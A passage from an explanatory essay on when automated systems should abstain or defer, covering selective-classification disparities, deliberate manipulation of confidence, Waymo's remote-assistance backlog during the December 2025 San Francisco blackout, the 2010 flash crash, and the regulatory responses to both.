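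A planner can also re-estimate the chosen path's risk with a second model. This removes the bias completely if the second model's errors are independent of the first's. But two models that use the same camera may share an error, and the second estimate will then repeat part of it.

### Uneven effects of abstaining

Abstaining can lower the average error while making some situations worse. The table gives an invented example of a detector used both during the day and at night.

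| Scene | Cases | Error without a gate | Cases accepted | Error among accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day | 900 | 5% | 800 | 1% |
| Night | 100 | 20% | 40 | 30% |
| All | 1,000 | 6.5% | 840 | 2.4% |

The error rate at night has risen from 20 to 30 per cent, even though the overall result looks like a success. This happens if the detector assigns higher confidence to its mistakes at night than to its correct answers, for example when it wrongly classifies a dark road as empty with high confidence. The gate also rejects 60 per cent of night cases but only 11 per cent of day cases, so people who travel at night get less service as well as more errors.

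In *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) found that letting a model abstain more often on real image and text datasets often widened the differences in accuracy between groups, and sometimes lowered accuracy for the worst-served group. When they first trained a model to be about equally accurate on every group, abstention improved accuracy for all groups more evenly. This remedy requires group labels during training, and engineers may not have thought of every group that matters.

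A separate threshold for each scene type is simpler. At night, a stricter threshold would help if the remaining predictions were more often right. In the example, they would probably be wrong more often, because the detector assigns higher confidence to its errors than to its correct answers. The engineer would then have to improve the detector, add a sensor that works in the dark, or keep the car off the road at night. Reporting acceptance and error rates separately for each scene would reveal the problem even when the average looks good, but wouldn't fix it.

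### Deliberate manipulation

People may also deliberately make a system wrongly confident. They might alter what a car's cameras record, or place orders that make a market look as though it is about to move. They can also make a system needlessly unsure. If a car stops whenever its confidence falls, a vandal could use this to block a road, and a rival trader could profit from knowing when a trading program will withdraw from the market.

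Calibration on ordinary data offers little protection against deliberately manipulated inputs, because it is measured when nobody is choosing inputs to cause errors. Training on manipulated examples can make known attacks less effective, but success against those doesn't show how the system will handle new ones. A monitor might detect unusual inputs, unless an attacker has made them look normal.

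Independent evidence is a more general defence. Guo and colleagues suggested that a car whose camera network is unsure about an obstacle should rely more on its other sensors when deciding whether to brake. To guard against manipulation, the car should compare the camera with those sensors even when the network is sure, since an attacker wants to make it falsely confident. This makes an attack harder only if the same trick doesn't also fool the other sensors. A trading firm can limit its losses by capping its positions however confident the model is, but the cap also reduces profits when the confidence is justified.

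## What happens when many systems hold back at the same moment?

Even well-calibrated confidence can cause trouble when thousands of systems act on it at once. An engineer who sets a gate usually works out the consequences for a single car or trader. A robotaxi that waits half a minute at a junction delays a few drivers, but several hundred waiting at neighbouring junctions can hold up ambulances and fire engines. A shared cause, such as a power cut, can make them all unsure together, at a time when blocked streets do the most harm.

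A trading firm that stops quoting prices for a minute gives up a little profit. But if every firm stops in the same minute, anyone who needs to sell may find no buyer at a sensible price.

### The San Francisco blackout

On Saturday 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes send remote assistance a request to confirm that it is safe to go, then wait for the answer. Waymo (2026) told the California Public Utilities Commission, which licenses robotaxi services, that its cars had no notable trouble in the first hours. At about 5 p.m., requests rose far above normal and answers slowed, leaving some cars stopped at dark junctions. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 p.m. and resumed it in most areas the next day.

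According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, a blog post from three days later, the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday, so they could usually handle one. The weak point was the confirmation check, a precaution Waymo had introduced when it was first deploying its cars. The check had worked in smaller outages.

Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars spent time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops that met the commission's definition of a stoppage, which is two minutes or more in which a car can't proceed without outside help. The car drove on by itself after more than 96 per cent of these stops. Waymo points out that some of them had other causes, such as congestion. SFCTA, the county transportation authority, reports that over 1,500 robotaxis stalled, but this seems to confuse stops with cars.

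*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), filed jointly with the city's fire, police and emergency departments, reports that a disabled Waymo car stopped an ambulance on its way to a call, which it reached 40 minutes late. Another car blocked a fire crew responding to a burning building. Dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times and spent most of the time on hold, including most of one 53-minute call. The blackout had therefore overloaded both remote assistance and the hotline meant to deal with remote assistance failures.

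SFMTA found 42 reported incidents involving driverless cars that afternoon and evening, compared with six on the previous Saturday. The city can't fully separate the effects of the cars from those of the blackout, and its staff were too busy to record everything. Most of the reports came between 6 and 8 p.m., after Waymo had suspended service. Stopping new trips doesn't clear the streets at once, because the cars still have to park or drive back to a depot, possibly past more dark signals.

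### How the queue overflows

A sensible check can fail suddenly, as an invented example shows. Suppose 70 agents each take 30 seconds to answer a request, so together they can answer 140 a minute. On an ordinary day, each of 1,000 cars asks for help once every half hour. That makes about 33 requests a minute, enough to keep about 17 agents busy. If the requests are independent, the number per minute typically varies by only about 6, so it would practically never exceed 140.

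In a blackout, the requests have a common cause. If each car meets a dark signal every two minutes, the fleet meets 500 a minute, and the agents fall behind once cars ask at more than 28 per cent of them. The queue doesn't grow forever, because a stopped car doesn't reach another signal. If a car asks at a share r of dark signals and the agents are fully occupied, the number of stopped cars settles at about:

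stopped cars = 1,000 − 280 / r

| Share of dark signals at which cars ask | Requests a minute at the start | Cars stopped at any moment | Average stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50 | 24 | 0.5 minutes |
| 20% | 100 | 48 | 0.5 minutes |
| 40% | 200 | 300 | 2.1 minutes |
| 60% | 300 | 533 | 3.8 minutes |
| 100% | 500 | 720 | 5.1 minutes |

Doubling the share from 20 to 40 per cent increases the number of stopped cars sixfold. Slower answers have a similar effect. If each answer takes a minute instead of 30 seconds, perhaps because the streets are crowded and hard to make out on video, a share of 20 per cent stops 300 cars.

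The real evening can't have followed these figures closely. Even if all 7,000 crossings had taken place in the hour before Waymo suspended the service, the hypothetical agents could have handled the resulting 117 requests a minute. Waymo probably had fewer agents available, or they took longer over each request, or they were answering many other questions. According to SFCTA, Waymo declined to disclose its ratio of remote operators to cars at a city hearing in March 2026, so outsiders can't tell which of these happened.

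The earlier rule for deferring to a helper doesn't count the delay that a request causes for other cars. When all 70 agents are busy, each extra request delays every later one by about 0.43 seconds. If the backlog lasts another hour, one extra request delays 8,400 later ones and adds an hour to the fleet's total waiting time. The car that sent it may have waited only two minutes. A gate designed for one car will therefore send too many requests in a blackout, even if its confidence is perfectly calibrated.

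### What critics and regulators made of it

In Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies*, experts initially suspected that the cars had lost their mobile connection to remote assistance. Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, written for Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, considered this and two other possibilities: the cars might have rejected every suggestion from the remote staff, or a poor system for sorting requests might have caused escalating delays. Waymo's later account of a backlog best fits the last possibility.

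Smith also noticed that some robotaxis were blocking others. Clearing such a jam may require moving particular cars first, which is difficult if the software and the remote staff treat each car as independent. He has argued for years that the definition of a minimal risk condition should include a minimum standard of safety. In his view, if a car pauses in an active lane where a human driver wouldn't, it arguably belongs in a lower class of automation that still relies on a person as its fallback.

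Koopman blamed Waymo's operations more than its software. Fortune quotes him calling the event an "operational management failure" and arguing that Waymo should have suspended service as soon as its cars began having problems. Missy Cummings, a robotics professor and former adviser to the federal road safety regulator, told Axios that a power cut in California was not an edge case. She wants federal rules that require backup remote operations, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises*. She and Koopman both think companies should need further permits once their fleets pass a certain size.

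Waymo has since added an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals. It can also mark a region as blacked out to inform cars there of the cause, so that they send fewer requests. At the March hearing, the company described a triage system for operational problems and more training for hotline staff.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which decides whether driverless cars may use public roads, adopted new rules in April 2026. Companies must answer first responders within 30 seconds and direct their cars out of an emergency zone within two minutes of an official message (California DMV, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, 2026). Digital Policy Alert gives 1 July as the start date for the emergency provisions. Companies must also report immobilised cars, and the DMV can restrict the size of a fleet.

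These rules address the city's main complaints, but for remote staff the announcement mentions only qualifications, permits and training, not a minimum number per car. An order to leave a zone could also set off a new burst of requests. In the invented example with a share of 40 per cent, a car that needed just one answer from remote staff would take more than two minutes to leave the zone, unless the company moved it to the front of the queue.

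The California Public Utilities Commission has done less. San Diego's transit agency objected to Waymo's expansion, partly because stalled cars might block buses and trolleys as they had in the blackout. After asking Waymo to describe its procedures for major disruptions, the commission's staff approved the expansion in August in *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026). They ruled that the objection was outside their authority and left road safety to the DMV.

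San Francisco had asked the commission to make disaster planning an early priority. *Track 1A Decision* (Baker, 2026), a commissioner's proposal published in September, covers exemptions, permits, service areas, airports and purpose-built vehicles, but has no section on outages. It takes effect only if the commission approves it. *Federal lawmaker steps in after S.F. Waymo fiascos* (Pho, 2026) reports a separate proposal for federal standards to keep robotaxis from blocking first responders.

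### The flash crash of 2010

Financial markets had a similar problem on 6 May 2010. American share indices, already down about 4 per cent that day, fell another 5 to 6 per cent within minutes, then recovered almost as fast. Two regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), reconstructed the events in a joint report later that year.

At 2:32 p.m., a program used by a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts (futures on the S&P 500 share index) worth about $4.1 billion. The program was set to sell at 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. High-frequency traders bought some of the contracts and then traded them rapidly among themselves. This raised the volume, so the program sold faster. Orders to buy E-minis soon shrank to less than 1 per cent of their level that morning.

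At 2:45:28, a safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange stopped E-mini trading for five seconds because further trades would have moved the price too far. Selling pressure eased and more buyers appeared. When trading resumed, the price steadied and then began to rise. We can't conclude from one episode that the halt caused the recovery, but the halt gave buyers time to respond while nobody could sell.

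By then, a separate crisis had begun in individual shares. Many of the firms that normally quote prices used software that paused when prices moved beyond preset limits, so that staff could check whether the price data were wrong, how much the firm had lost and whether its positions were too large. Some firms then resumed quoting with worse prices or smaller orders, and others withdrew completely.

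Suppose 20 firms are each willing to buy 5,000 shares at about $40. If one of them pauses, the other 19 can still buy 50,000 shares near that price. If all 20 pause after the same 5 per cent fall, a sale of that size goes to whatever orders are left. On 6 May 2010 these included stub quotes, which are orders that firms had placed at absurd prices only to meet a duty to quote something. Some shares traded at a cent and others at $100,000. The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at prices at least 60 per cent away from those of a few minutes earlier.

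These pauses came from checks on prices, data, losses and positions, not from a neural network's uncertainty, so the crash is not evidence about how well uncertainty estimates work. It does show what can happen when many firms have the same fallback and the same event triggers it.

The causes of the first fall are still in dispute. Some researchers think the mutual fund's program mattered less than the regulators concluded. A London trader, Navinder Sarao, later pleaded guilty to manipulating the E-mini market with orders he intended to cancel. There is less dispute that the firms that quoted share prices withdrew.

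### Comparing the remedies

The five-second halt and the firms' own pauses had opposite effects because the halt stopped both buyers and sellers, whereas most of the sellers kept going when firms paused separately. Regulators therefore extended coordinated halts after the crash. From 2013, all American share trading stopped for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 fell 7 per cent, unless the fall came late in the trading day. Exchanges also set a moving band around the price of each share, and trading in that share paused if its price stayed at the edge of the band.

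Trading halts can cause problems too. On 24 August 2015, trading paused nearly 1,300 times in 471 American shares and funds, and traders struggled to price funds when the shares inside them had stopped trading. China introduced a market-wide halt rule in January 2016 and suspended it within a week, after the rule had closed the market early on two days. One explanation for the early closures is that investors who expected a halt rushed to sell before it came.

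Other rules apply to firms. American regulators banned stub quotes and required brokers to check orders against risk limits before sending them. European rules in force since 2018 require automated trading firms that act as market makers to quote prices for part of each day, but exempt them in exceptional circumstances. The exemption limits how much the rule can help in a crash, but without it a firm might have to keep buying until it failed.

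A city can't copy the five-second halt, because fires and ambulance calls continue while the cars stand still. The nearest equivalent is to suspend the service early, which also needs preparation. If 1,000 cars each cross ten dark traffic signals on the way home and request help at 28 per cent of them, the 70 hypothetical agents would need 20 minutes to handle the 2,800 requests. Parking some cars nearby and sending the rest home in waves, as Waymo did, spreads these requests out.

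Extra staff would shorten the queue, but handling 500 requests a minute would take 250 agents, compared with 17 on an ordinary day. Lowering the request rate would reduce the number of agents needed. Answering every request would take 100 agents at a share of 40 per cent, but cutting the share to 20 per cent would leave the original 70 with time to spare.

Sharing information about the outage can reduce requests by resolving the cars' uncertainty. This is better than letting the cars act at lower confidence, which would also reduce requests but make more of their decisions wrong. For example, a camera may see no lit lamp at a junction. On an ordinary day, one signal in 10,000 has failed and the camera also misses one working lamp in 10,000, so the chance that the signal is really dark is about half. In an area where nine signals in ten have no power, the chance is above 0.9999. The car can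 then treat the junction as a four-way stop without sending a request or lowering its confidence threshold.

However, a shared map of the outage can be wrong for every car at once. If the map still shows a blackout after the power has returned, a car that misses a red light will treat the junction as a four-way stop while drivers on the other road have a green light. The company therefore needs to remove outages from the map as promptly as it adds them, perhaps by checking whether its cars are detecting lit signals again.

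### Traders that learn from the same data

Financial authorities have started to worry about correlated behaviour among AI traders. In 2024 the Financial Stability Board, which brings together central banks, finance ministries and regulators, listed market correlations among the main risks of AI in finance. The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned in April 2025 that more advanced AI trading strategies could lead firms to take similar positions and act alike under stress, which would amplify shocks. Neither warning included a measurement of how often AI traders already withdraw together.

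A firm can't detect this danger from its own records. Suppose 20 firms each pause 1 per cent of the time. If they pause independently, even ten will practically never pause at once. But if half of each firm's pauses come from a trigger they all share, such as a detector of unusual market data bought from the same supplier, all 20 will pause together 0.5 per cent of the time. That is about two minutes in a trading day of six and a half hours, and each firm's acceptance rate is still 99 per cent.

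A robotaxi company can simulate a blackout or an earthquake for its whole fleet, because all its cars run similar software. It can count how many cars would ask for help in the same minute and compare this with the number of requests its staff can handle. Koopman suggested mock disaster drills with city officials, and SFMTA asked regulators to make companies take part in joint exercises. A trading firm can't run this test on a whole market, because it doesn't have its rivals' models. An exchange or a regulator could ask many firms how their systems would respond to the same hypothetical market crash, and add up the orders that would disappear.
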